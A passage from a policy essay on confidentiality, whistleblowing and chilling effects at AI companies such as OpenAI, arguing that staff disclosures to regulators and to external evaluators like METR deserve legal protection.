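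In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had earlier received an official warning for sharing a memo about poor security with the board. In January 2026, Sayidali and colleagues write, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Employees may reasonably wonder whether OpenAI punishes criticism, though outsiders can't tell from these cases.

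### Confidentiality and the chilling effect

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Details of their infrastructure could help a thief steal a model, and a leaked safety test becomes useless if its questions end up in training data. Companies also hold customers' private conversations. If staff thought a colleague might forward any message to an outside group, they might write less about their doubts, and investigators would later have fewer records of what the company knew.

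These reasons for restricting disclosure apply much less to reports to regulators than to leaks to the press. The engineer could report the switched model to a regulator by giving two version numbers and two dates, without revealing how the company trained either version. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so an official can receive a secret without having to make it public.

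The researchers warned in their letter that communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. Both claims come from people in conflict with the company, and neither is supported by measurements. But this kind of fear would leave few visible traces, because there is rarely a record of what people decide not to say.

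Vague rules can discourage even people who intend to obey them. Suppose an employee believes that any one conversation with an evaluator has a 5% chance of leading to an accusation of misconduct. Over 20 independent conversations, the chance of at least one accusation is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

An employee whose job involves talking to evaluators at METR every week would have good reason to say as little as possible. This matters more now that OpenAI and Anthropic have let evaluators in, because evaluators working inside a company still depend on staff to explain where to look.

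A company could reduce the risk by giving staff a written list of what they may tell each evaluator and naming someone to answer questions about unclear cases within a day. Lawmakers could go further and protect good-faith disclosures to an evaluator the company has given access, if the disclosures fall within the agreed scope and the evaluator must keep them confidential. This would protect an engineer who tells METR that the model it tested is not the one on the company's servers, but not someone who sends infrastructure plans to an organization of their own choosing, which seems to be what Bullock had in mind.
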